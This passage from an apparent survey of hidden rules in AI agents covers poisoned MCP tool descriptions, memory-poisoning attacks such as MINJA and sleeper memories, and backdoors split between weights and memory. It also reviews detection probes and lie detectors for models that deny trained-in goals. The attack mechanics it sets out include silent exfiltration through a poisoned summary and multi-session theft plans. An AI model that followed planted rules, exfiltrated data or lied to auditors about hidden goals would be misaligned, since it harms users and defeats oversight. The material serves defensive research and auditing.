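F_claimed ≠ F_actual    or    E_actual ⊈ E_claimed
```

F is what the tool does, and E is the set of its side effects. The second condition means the code has at least one effect that the description leaves out. In one example, a weather lookup also saves the city in the user's history and reports the query to an analytics service.

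Their AI-based checker flagged 9.93% of 19,200 pairs of tool descriptions and code, taken from 2,214 servers, as mismatched. Most of the flagged descriptions misrepresented what the tool does, often by overstating it. Many of these mismatches may be due to outdated documentation rather than sabotage, but in either case the model relies on the description because it doesn't have access to the code when it chooses a tool. If the catalogue search put vendor X first in every list of accounting software, its description could still be an ordinary sentence about searching a catalogue.

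If the server runs on the operator's computer, an auditor can read its code and pin the package version by its hash. But *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found that 24.5% of 1,063 coding-agent set-ups that use MCP left a package's version unpinned, so a later installation might fetch different code. As *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out, signing the package, like signing a chat template, doesn't show what the code does with the data it receives.

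When a tool runs on a remote server, the operator has only black-box access to it. An auditor can send test searches and read the results, but the server could rank vendor X first only for certain customers, or start doing so after the audit. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several changes that can leave a tool's description intact, including new code, a compromised software dependency and a redirected connection. Hashing the tool definition would not reveal any of these changes.

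The public registry of MCP servers doesn't record versions of tool definitions, so it gives little help. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that 40.6% of servers with several registered versions had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier, and 4.2% had moved to a different host. An operator who insists on inspecting the code has to choose a tool that can run locally. If the tool only runs remotely, the operator can compare its results with another source, for instance by checking a sample of recommendations against a second catalogue.

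### Limits on permissions

Permissions can limit what a poisoned tool or skill does even when nobody has detected it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that users be able to see the inputs to any tool call before they leave the computer, and to refuse the call. A user who saw the full inputs in the Cursor demonstration could have noticed the login keys.

A technical limit prevents a harm only if it blocks the actions that cause that harm. Codex's sandbox kept the agent inside the project folder, but Qu and colleagues got the agent to write poisoned settings files there, which could affect later software installations. The sandbox could not distinguish these files from ordinary settings files.

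Skills may include a permission setting called "allowed-tools". *Scanning the Harness* explains that, despite the setting's name, it approves the listed tools in advance and leaves the others available. An auditor who finds a short list therefore still has to check which other tools the agent can use.

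## Experiments with poisoned agent memory

An operator can review a tool definition or a skill before connecting it, but an agent writes its own memory while it works. Anything that influences what the agent saves, such as a document, a web page or another customer's question, can therefore add a rule to memory that remains there in later sessions.

### The write, store, retrieve and act cycle

During a session, the agent or another part of the harness writes a note. The harness stores it after the session ends. In a later session, the harness retrieves some or all of the stored notes and adds them to the context, and the model acts on them. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write this cycle as two equations:

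```
M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)
y  = G( U′, R(U′, M′) )
```

U is everything the user supplies in the first session, including attached documents, and U′ is the corresponding input in a later session. M and M′ are the memory before and after the first session. W writes notes, R retrieves them, and G generates the response y.

The attacker's document appears only in the first equation, and the harmful response appears only in the second. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant to summarise a brochure, and text in the brochure leads the assistant to save a note that the company has chosen vendor X for its accounts. A month later, the employee asks about accounting software, and the assistant recommends vendor X. The first transcript contains an accurate summary, and in the second the assistant seems to respect a customer's preference. An auditor would have to find the note to connect the two.

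Assistants write memories in two main ways. In some assistants, the model calls a memory tool during the conversation. Others use an external manager, a second model that reads the conversation afterwards and extracts facts worth keeping.

### A demonstration on Amazon Bedrock Agents

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) shows the cycle on a commercial platform. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents and kept the default prompts. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation. The platform can keep the summary for up to 365 days and adds it to the system instructions of that user's later sessions.

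A test user asked the assistant to read a web page about national parks that also contained invisible instructions. The instructions targeted the summariser, so the assistant's reply looked normal. The summary correctly listed the user's goals and the assistant's actions, but also included the attacker's instructions. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to an outside server.

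This was a single demonstration with no reported success rate, and the team had left Amazon's filter for prompt attacks off. Amazon said the filter provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this attack, and doesn't consider it a vulnerability in the platform. Bedrock can also log every prompt. Anyone who read the full prompt of the second session would have found the planted instructions, but the user had no reason to look.

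### How often sleeper memories get written

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step separately. Their attacker can alter a document that the user gives to the assistant, but can't read or edit the memory and takes no part in the later conversation. They paired 700 documents with false memories, 500 meant to change what the assistant said in conversation, such as which brand it favoured, and 200 meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploaded files. An AI judge counted an attempt as successful only if the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

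| Model | Conversation goals, memory tool | Conversation goals, external manager | Action goals, memory tool | Action goals, external manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
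| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

These rates come from an attack that the researchers optimised by automated search. A simpler attack, which added a fake user review to the document, worked less than 5% of the time on both GPT models.

The external manager receives the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document. An attacker therefore has to get the false claim into the reply first, where an attentive user might notice it. Swapping the manager can also change the risk, even if the main model stays the same. In a smaller test across all six assistants, the average success rate was 24.3% when Claude Haiku 4.5 managed the memory and 63.8% when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did.

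Failed attempts to poison an agent's memory often leave no visible warning. When Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing for a conversation goal, it openly refused in 41.9% of cases. When GPT-5.5 saved nothing, it openly refused in only 0.4% of cases and otherwise mostly answered the question.

A short warning in the system prompt did little to protect GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of the false memories about conversation. A longer instruction, refined by automated search, cut the rate to 6.2% or less for every model, but the rate rose to 64.6% on Kimi once the attacker adapted to this instruction. The best document scanner caught almost every altered document and flagged no clean ones. However, the researchers made the altered documents from 20 fixed templates, not with an attack designed to evade the scanner.

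### Retrieval, use and the whole attack

For the later steps, Pulipaka and colleagues gave every model the same number of planted memories, regardless of how many it had saved itself. Half of the new questions or tasks were related to the memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

| Step | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversation memory used, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
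| Action memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Action memory used, once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The paper's abstract and results show that 60–89% is the share of related tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted after receiving the memory. The introduction calls this a retrieval rate, but the actual retrieval rate was higher.

Whether a planted memory is retrieved also depends on the retrieval method. A vector search that returned 15 of 40 to 60 memories included planted action memories in 99% of unrelated tasks. Some products put every memory into the context instead of selecting among them.

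The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

```
P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved)
```

For GPT-5.4 with conversation goals and related questions, this gives 0.940 × 0.957 × 0.456 = 41.0%. Five models had complete results:

| Model | Conversation goals, related questions | Action goals, related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 65.0% |
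| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0% | 66.0% |

These figures are for the set-up in which a separate model chose the memories. In that set-up, the success rate with unrelated questions or tasks never exceeded 5%. When every memory was in the context instead, it reached 11% on unrelated agent tasks. The range of 41.0% to 73.9% therefore applies only to false memories about conversation that were relevant to the later question.

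Multiplying the rates works only if each one describes the cases in which the previous step succeeded, with the same model, kind of goal and retrieval method. Multiplying the highest rate for each step gives 99.8% × 98% × 89%, or about 87%, which no tested combination reached.

One of the paper's estimates is probably misleading because it combines results from different settings. The researchers hadn't measured how often models use memories returned by vector search, so they borrowed the rate from tests in which a model chose the memories. For Gemini on unrelated agent tasks, this gave an estimated success rate of 66.0% × 100% × 41.7% = 27.5%. But the borrowed 41.7% is based on only 12 memories, presumably the ones that best suited the task. When Gemini received all its memories, it used 7 of the 66 planted ones, for an overall success rate of 7%. The true rate for vector search is probably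 much closer to 7%.

Operators can also use separate rates for saving and acting on memories to find where a system is weak. Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a harmful action memory, but it acted on 60% of those it received for related tasks. It would be less safe in a system where another model writes the memory. *Bad Memory* (2026), which tested two agent systems with four models, similarly found that a model may refuse a malicious instruction but leave it in memory, where a weaker model may follow it.

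Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so these counts show that the attacks carry over to real products but don't measure how often a new attempt would work.

### Planting through questions and saved experience

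Some agents save past questions with their own reasoning and use them as examples for similar questions. If all users share this memory, one user can affect another. AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write records directly, but Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, show that an attacker can poison the memory with only ordinary user access. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker asks questions with a misleading remark attached and gradually shortens the remark. The agent ends up saving ordinary-looking questions with faulty reasoning that it wrote itself.

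On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later questions about the targeted subject received the attacker's reasoning. In a simulated web shop, MINJA redirected shoppers from one product to another in 77.4% of cases with GPT-4 and 98.9% with GPT-4o.

The memories in these tests were nearly empty at the start, and the attacker usually sent 15 questions alongside only 50 from other users. On one set of medical records, raising the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100 cut the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, but in two other settings the rate stayed above 80%. A large, busy memory may offer some protection, but Dong and colleagues didn't test one.

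They also asked GPT-4o to flag risky questions. It caught 123 of 135 attack questions on that medical dataset but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. In the web shop it flagged no harmless questions but caught only 53 of 135 attacks. Giving each user a separate memory prevents one user from directly poisoning another's, although an attacker could still take over someone's account.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false success stories in the memory of a data-analysis agent. They gave the agent a document whose code built a memory of 110 records of past tasks, 10 of which recommended unsafe shortcuts as proven methods. Across 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the memory.

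Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval. Their attack also requires an agent that runs code from documents, and an attacker who can exploit that could do much worse than edit its memory. The retrieval result is still useful. Their agent takes the best matches from both a keyword search and a vector search, so a record has to do well in only one to be retrieved, whereas Thornton's weighted score rewards documents that do well in both.

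### Rules split between memory and weights

In all these attacks the weights stay clean. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, divide a rule between the two placements. The attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it, and a victim uses it in an agent with memory. After a single trigger, the model carries out a plan over several sessions. Dai and colleagues describe each step as

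```
(s, σ) → ( δ(s, σ), λ(s, σ) )
```

Here s is the stage the plan has reached, σ is what the current session offers (such as the available tools), δ gives the next stage, and λ gives the action. The weights contain δ and λ, which determine what to do at each stage. The memory contains the current stage s, the trigger string, and any data collected so far.

In the main experiment, the agent never had file and network tools in the same session:

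| Stage in memory | What the session offers | What the altered model does |
|---|---|---|
| None | The trigger | Saves the trigger and the stage "collect" |
| Collect | File tools | Saves the target information and the stage "send" |
| Send | Network tools | Sends the information out |
| Collect or send | Neither of the tools it needs | Waits |

Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters completed the whole plan in 71.7% to 94.7% of runs. Two of them reached 85% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness. Another version activated only after the agent had seen three different business conditions, one per session and in any order, so no single session contained the complete trigger. It succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs.

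To test what the weights contribute, the researchers replaced the training examples for one step with harmless ones. They then started the model at that step with the right notes already in memory. The model failed at that step every time, while the other steps mostly still worked, so the notes alone are not enough to make the model follow the rule.

Wiping the memory would stop a plan in progress, but the weights would still respond to the next trigger. Replacing the weights would leave only some odd notes in memory. A weight-level audit would have to supply the trigger or a matching set of notes to elicit this behaviour, though an auditor might see part of it by chance. Some models took a step of the plan without a trigger, in up to 7.3% of runs in the main experiment.

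### A defence that follows writes and later use

Filters that inspect each action separately can miss an attack whose individual steps look harmless. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, describe a project note requiring a diagnostic section in every release report. A later settings file defines that section as text copied from a private file. Their benchmark, ClawTrojan, contains 339 such attacks, and 95.5% of them succeeded against GPT-5.4. No attack succeeded against the same model in their trial of the older AgentDojo benchmark.

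Their defence, DASGuard, works at the boundary between the agent and its files:

1. It records where each piece of content came from and which other content it was derived from.
2. When the agent tries to change a file, DASGuard applies the edit to a shadow copy and scans the new text for instructions or lasting rules.
3. It checks whether the user or the system prompt authorised the change.
4. It then allows the edit, removes the suspicious part or blocks it, before the real file changes.

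DASGuard also records the suspicious text it finds and scans that text again if a later step reuses it. This is useful because agents sometimes move risky instructions into more trusted files, as *Bad Memory* reports.

Tan and colleagues report that DASGuard gives strong protection, but the benchmark has only 23 samples for measuring false alarms, so each false alarm changes the rate by more than 4 percentage points. DASGuard also treats user input as trusted, so it may miss MINJA, which arrives as a user's question. A scan for instructions could overlook a note that the company has chosen vendor X, because the note reads like a fact.

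### What an audit of memory needs

The basic record is a log of what caused each memory entry. For the purchasing assistant, it might look like this:

| Entry | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The company has twelve employees | 2 March | Typed by the user |
| The company has chosen vendor X for its accounts | 9 March | Text in an uploaded brochure |
| The user prefers short answers | 12 March | Typed by the user |

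The second entry looks as ordinary as the others unless the auditor reads its cause. Srivastava and He propose, but didn't test, having the agent sign each record after completing a task so that it can ignore records from elsewhere. Signatures would stop their own attack but not MINJA or sleeper memories, because in those attacks the agent writes the false record itself and would sign it.

Dated snapshots of an agent's memory show when an entry appeared and how it changed. Bedrock's default summariser receives earlier summaries as part of its input, so a planted sentence could pass into a new summary and lose its link to the web page it came from. Snapshots also let an auditor check how long a planted rule survives. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tests this survival by activating a planted rule after several rounds of harmless use, and the agent may still retrieve and follow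 it.

With a snapshot, the auditor can replay a suspicious request under different conditions:

| Where the rule is | Suspect model with memory | Suspect model without memory | Reference copy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Vendor X | Normal answer | Vendor X |
| Weights | Vendor X | Vendor X | Normal answer |
| Split between both | Vendor X | Normal answer | Normal answer |

Without the last column, a split rule looks the same as one stored only in memory, so an operator might wipe the memory but keep the altered model. Each replay needs several runs because models don't always use a retrieved memory. It also needs simulated tools so that the assistant doesn't place a real order. If the company really had chosen vendor X, the result would look like the first row, so the auditor still needs the log to tell whether the preference was planted.

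Once an auditor has confirmed a planted entry, rebuilding the memory from trusted records is safer than deleting that entry alone, because the agent may have copied it elsewhere. Rebuilding may lose some of the user's genuine preferences. The operator shouldn't rebuild the memory by summarising the old conversations again, because the malicious page may still be in them. None of these experiments measured how well such an audit works. Dai and colleagues recommend auditing behaviour and data flow across sessions, but say the effectiveness and cost of this approach still need testing.

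### Tests before release and users' privacy

Before release, an assistant has no memories of its users, so a tester can measure how easily it saves false memories and whether it acts on them, but not whether it will have any after release. An operator therefore has to repeat the audit once the memory contains real people's information. The pre-release test also has to cover more than one session. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents can resist direct attacks and complete ordinary tasks well but still be vulnerable when they reuse stored material. An attack that fails at first can also leave something behind that causes harm later.

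That information may include health problems, religious practices or money worries, and people may not want an auditor to read it. The operator can reduce the intrusion by starting with the log of what caused each memory, without the memories themselves. If one brochure led to new memories for 300 customers, that is suspicious whatever the memories contain. But checking the log this way won't expose an attack on a single person, and a document's name or web address can also reveal private information.

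Reading the entries wouldn't always reveal which ones were planted either. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false personal details, including health conditions, and models often treated them as real needs. An auditor can't tell from a note saying a user has diabetes whether it is true, but the user can. An assistant that shows people their saved memories, with the source of each one, therefore allows a check that an outside auditor can't make alone.

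## Experiments that compare placements, and what interpretability tools see of each

The success rates for poisoned documents, tools and memory come from experiments with different models, tasks and definitions of success, so they don't show which placement is the most dangerous. A fair comparison would require attacking different parts of the same agents.

### Seven attacks in one framework

BackdoorAgent, a framework by Feng and colleagues, comes closest to this. It runs seven published attacks on four kinds of agent: those that answer questions, write code, make driving decisions or use websites. Each attack enters at the planning, memory or tool-use stage.

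With GPT models, the average result was 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks. The paper's abstract calls these figures trigger persistence, but they are average attack success rates, and they leave out the web agent. Splitting them by attack gives a less tidy picture:

| Stage | Attack | Average success with GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | BadChain | 43.6% |
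| Memory | PoisonedRAG | 81.4% |
| Memory | AgentPoison | 78.4% |
| Memory | TrojanRAG | 74.1% |
| Tools | AdvAgent | 87.7% |
| Tools | DemonAgent | 32.9% |

If Feng and colleagues had left out DemonAgent, tools would have ranked first. The planning figure comes from BadChain alone, because they ran the other planning attack, BadAgent, only on open models. On the driving task with those open models, BadChain succeeded about 95% of the time and BadAgent about 24%, so two attacks at the same stage can differ more in success rate than the stages do.

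The results also vary with the task and the model. DemonAgent succeeded against GPT models about 4% of the time on coding tasks, but 62% and 83% of the time on driving tasks. On the web task, no attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 9% of the time, while five of the six attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least 86% of the time. On Claude, planning attacks succeeded 10% of the time and memory attacks 55%. On DeepSeek models, tool attacks succeeded slightly more often than memory attacks.

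The attacks also assume different levels of access. Feng and colleagues list BadChain and AdvAgent as needing only black-box access and the other five as needing white-box access. All three memory attacks poison what the agent retrieves, and TrojanRAG also tampers with the retriever, so the 77.97% figure is weak evidence about false notes that an agent writes itself. There is no separate figure for rules in the weights. An operator can conclude that all three stages are vulnerable, but can't tell from these results which one to check first.

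Feng and colleagues also tried a detection method that looks for unusually probable words in a model's output. It was developed for models that give a single response. In agents, the attacker's words were only slightly more probable than other words, and not consistently. An agent's harmful action may come several steps after the trigger, mixed with ordinary planning and tool results.

### Three audits called interpretability

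Interpretability tools examine a model's internals instead of its output, and the term covers at least three kinds of audit. An auditor can read the weight file without running the model, as Khilar's method does with the suspect model. An auditor can also run the model alone on test prompts and read its activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for several of their AuditBench tools, using 50 generic investigation prompts. Finally, an auditor can read the activations inside the live system, while the model processes its real prompt, documents, tools and memory.

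A rule stored outside the weights never reaches the model in the first two audits, so they give the same result whether or not it exists. In the live system, it reaches the model at different times depending on where it is:

| Where the rule is | Weight file | Model run alone | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Present | Present, but perhaps inactive without the trigger | Present, but perhaps inactive without the trigger |
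| System prompt | Absent | Absent | In the context on every request |
| Tool definition | Absent | Absent | Usually in the context on every request |
| Chat template with a condition | Absent | Absent, unless the auditor uses the supplied template | In the context only on triggered requests |
| Retrieval corpus or memory | Absent | Absent | In the context when the system retrieves it |
| Skill | Absent | Absent | In the context when the agent opens it |

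The template is the hardest case for live monitoring, because Fogel and colleagues' altered template leaves the activations unchanged until the trigger arrives. The vendor X rule, if placed in the system prompt, affects the activations on every request, including questions about printers, but a tool might not be able to pick out that one sentence from the operator's other instructions.

### Detecting instructions as they arrive

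Most of the evidence on live monitoring comes from detectors for prompt injection, which look for instructions in documents and tool results. An early example is TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) presented in *Get my drift?* It takes two readings of the model's activations at the last token of the context:

```
Δ = activations(user's task + external text) − activations(user's task)
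```

If the external text is only information, the model's task should stay the same, but an instruction in the text may change it. A simple classifier learns to recognize such changes in Δ. On six models, it separated clean from poisoned text with an AUC above 0.99. The test attacks included jailbreaks and malicious requests, which were not in the training data.

The subtraction relies on the user's task being trustworthy. A rule in the system prompt would be present in both readings, so much of its effect would probably cancel out. The detector also responds to what the model treats as an instruction. It rated the same question as more suspicious when phrased as a command than when it occurred naturally in the text. A product comparison that praises vendor X and gives no instructions might therefore go undetected.

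Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied agents that work over many steps rather than models answering single questions. They used eight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They trained linear probes on the activations just before the model began its reply, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an attack. Each probe was trained on 8 combinations of task area, attack and agent instructions, and tested on 16 in which all three were new. The probes' AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions in the activations averaged between 0.46 and 0.59.

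The probes also detected attacks that another AI model had rewritten repeatedly until they fooled the agent, with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on two models. However, the attacker was not trying to fool the probes.

The probe worked without the agent's own activations. Dong and colleagues ran other models' transcripts through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a probe on its activations did about as well as probes on each model's own. An operator who uses a closed model could apply this method to the agent's logs, but it would only find attacks that appear in the logged text. If the closed model had the vendor X rule in its weights, Qwen3-8B's activations would contain no trace of it.

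### Noticing an attack and following it

A model can register an attack internally and still carry it out. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites Dong and colleagues' analysis of 634 agent turns in which the probe had correctly raised an alarm. In 47% of them, Qwen3-8B's written reasoning mentioned the risk, but the model still took no protective action. In another 31%, the reasoning didn't mention the risk. When Dong and colleagues used the alarm to insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 2.9% of the time instead of 47.2%. On a larger model, where 34.6% of attacks had worked before, none did.

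Gupta and Tembey tested five detection methods on the same 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless inputs. They scored successful and failed attacks separately. These are the AUCs for a Qwen and a Gemma model:

| Method | What it looks for | Qwen, attack succeeded | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | An injected instruction | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
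| J-lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's request | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | Outside text that the model represents like a system instruction | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | Exposure to an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at finding attacks that failed, perhaps because a blatant attack is easy both to recognise and to refuse. The other three were better at finding attacks that succeeded. A hidden rule is supposed to look ordinary, so a detector that looks for suspicious wording might miss a catalogue entry that leads the assistant to recommend vendor X. A detector that measures how much the entry influences the answer would have a better chance of finding it.

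The experiment used only two models and one prompt format, and the researchers had to adapt the methods. Successful and failed attacks may also have differed in length or wording. But Gupta and Tembey cite a separate study, BASIS, with a similar result. Its detector identified injections with an AUC of 1.000, but the same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of only 0.707. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953.

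High scores can also come from shortcuts. Gupta and Tembey describe one study in which the length or position of the injected text could explain a probe's near-perfect AUC, and another in which probes had partly learned to recognise which dataset an example came from. Dong and colleagues found that larger training sets reduce such shortcuts.

Probes can be sensitive to the rest of the prompt as well. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), shortening the prompt reduced the AUC of ordinary probes by an average of 11.1 percentage points across six sets of trivia questions. Those probes weren't looking for hidden rules, but the result suggests that an auditor can't assume an alarm threshold set on the bare model will work in the purchasing assistant.

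All these methods need white-box access to the agent's model while it runs, except reading logs through another model. *DriftNet* (2026) points out this limitation and proposes a detector that uses only the logged steps. None of these experiments planted rules in chat templates or agent memory. MindGuard and RevPRAG, mentioned earlier, cover tool definitions and retrieved passages.

### The same behaviour, prompted and trained in

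The most direct comparison of placements is a study of lying, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). The researchers started with system prompts that described a hidden behaviour. One told the model that the user was female, and to use this knowledge but deny having it. They collected the model's answers, had another model make small edits, and trained the original model on the edited answers without the system prompt. This moved the behaviour from the prompt into the weights. They made 13 such models from two similar 27-billion-parameter models.

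They then tested four lie detectors. One is an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Two are activation probes, one of which, Did-You-Lie, reads the activations as the model answers a question about whether it has just lied. The fourth uses the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. The table leaves out the judge and gives the balanced accuracy of the other three. This is the average of the detection rate for lies and the rate of correctly clearing honest answers, so 0.5 is chance:

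| Detector | Prompted lies about trivia | Hidden behaviours trained in | The gender secret, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | Near chance |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | Near chance |

Both the training and the kind of lie changed between the first column and the second, so either could explain the drop. The last column separates the two explanations by testing the gender secret when it was only in the prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions failed there too, so these detectors don't suit this kind of lie. Only the Did-You-Lie probe worked on the prompted version, which suggests that training the behaviour into the weights made it harder to detect, though this evidence comes from one detector and one type of secret.

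*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which introduced the unrelated questions, reported that the method carried over from prompted lies to models fine-tuned to lie. Cooney and colleagues suggest that many earlier test models may not have been lying in the relevant sense, because a model trained to give a false answer may simply have learned that answer. They therefore kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed it using the hidden information. This selection partly explains why the AI judge did best on the trained models, at 0.82.

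A better probe recovered much of the lost performance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained more complex probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the context alone showed whether a statement was false. They tested the probes on eight models with trained-in secrets, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied both a goal it had and goals it didn't have, and the probes had to tell the false denials from the true ones. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with gender secrets, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately does badly at maths.

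White-box access added little in this test. Simply comparing the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying a lie gave a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the researchers' most complex probe. The auditor also has to ask about the right goal. An auditor who asked the purchasing assistant whether it favoured vendor X might catch a false denial, but one who asked only about data theft would get an honest answer.

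Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also found limits to the value of access. They gave lie detectors the text of a reply, then the word probabilities, then the hidden layers one by one, starting nearest the output. Adding the first of these layers made the most difference. More layers didn't always help the detectors with kinds of lies that weren't in the training data.

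Lies that models tell without being instructed to may be even harder to detect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers with AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but its AUCs for uninstructed lies were only 0.53 to 0.72.

These studies concern lying, and the vendor X rule might not involve a lie, since the assistant could recommend vendor X with true statements about its product. The studies also compare only prompts with weights. Nobody in this literature has stored the same triggered rule in the weights, the template, a document, a tool definition and a memory record of one assistant and run the same interpretability tools on each version.

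### The case for auditing the weights

Someone who defends weight-level audits can accept all this and still argue that these audits deserve most of the specialised research. System prompts, templates, documents, tool descriptions and memories are all text, so a person or another AI model with access can read them, even if recognising a hostile sentence is difficult. Nobody can read a rule in the weights this way. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) similarly notes that there are several ways to recover a hidden system prompt, while trained-in objectives can be much harder to find.

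Methods developed on prompted behaviour can also help find behaviour trained into the weights. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracles partly on activations from models with unusual system prompts, and never on activations from fine-tuned models. The oracles could still recover some secrets that fine-tuning had put into the weights. On models trained to give hints about a secret word, an oracle named the word in 21% of tests, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Relying on an oracle alone is risky, however. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts that simple probes could still find in the activations.

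The defender can also return to the point that an audit of the model can measure how readily it obeys planted instructions. For a rule stored outside the weights,

```
P(harm) = P(rule reaches the model) × P(model obeys it | rule reaches the model)
```

Suppose, for illustration, that such a rule reaches the model in 4% of systems. A model that obeys 80% of planted instructions would put 3.2% of systems at risk, and one that obeys 10% would put 0.4%. If only 1% of systems had a rule in the model's weights, choosing the more resistant model would prevent more harm than a perfect scan of the weights.

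Activations might help to estimate the second factor. Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment that measured how similar a model's internal representation of injected text was to that of a real user message. Attack success rose from 2% for the least similar texts to 70% for the most similar. An auditor could therefore check whether a model keeps outside text separate from its user's requests.

This argument is much stronger for documents and tool results than for system prompts and templates. An assistant is supposed to follow its system prompt, but it has little reason to follow a sentence in a product brochure. Fogel and colleagues' altered templates put their instructions in the same privileged position as the system prompt. A model that ignored the vendor X sentence in its system prompt would probably ignore the company's real instructions too.

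### Rules split between weights and context

Some rules need both an altered model and a particular context. Dai and colleagues' agents, which kept part of a plan in memory, are one example. Karvonen and colleagues tested another, a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The tendency to follow these instructions is in the weights, but the instructions themselves are in the prompt.

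A weight-level audit of this model might find the habit but couldn't reveal which instruction a particular company's prompt contains. A reviewer who read only the prompt would see an odd string but might not know that the model acts on it. The activation oracle identified the instruction in 59% of tests, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. It could do this because the researchers collected activations while the model processed a prompt containing the instruction.

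Hollinsworth and colleagues built a case much closer to the vendor X rule. They trained a model to steer customers who ask about graphics processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model does this only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, and it behaves like the original model for free users.

With the enterprise label in the prompt, their probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. With the same weights but the free label, it flagged 2% of the model's denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent the goal as its own when the free label is present, in which case its denial isn't a lie and a lie detector has little to detect.

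The label is an ordinary business fact, so an auditor who read the system prompt would have no reason for suspicion. An auditor who tested the model without the label might also find nothing. To expose such a rule, the auditor has to run the suspect model with the prompts the operator really uses, including every customer category, and compare the answers. With three customer categories, four regions and two languages, each question needs 24 versions. The auditor could then repeat the questions on a reference copy of the model to see whether the preference for Bird Labs depends on the altered weights.

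## Scans of public repositories and reported incidents

Researchers planted nearly all the hidden rules in these experiments, so the results show what is possible, but not whether anyone has planted such a rule in a system that people use. Evidence on that comes from scans of public repositories and reports of incidents, and its strength varies widely.

### Grades of evidence

Matsuoka sorts evidence about attacks into four grades:

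| Grade | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers built the attack and measured it | *Sleeper Agents* |
| B | A real product or released model behaves dangerously, but nobody has established malicious intent | EchoLeak, a flaw in a Microsoft assistant, since patched |
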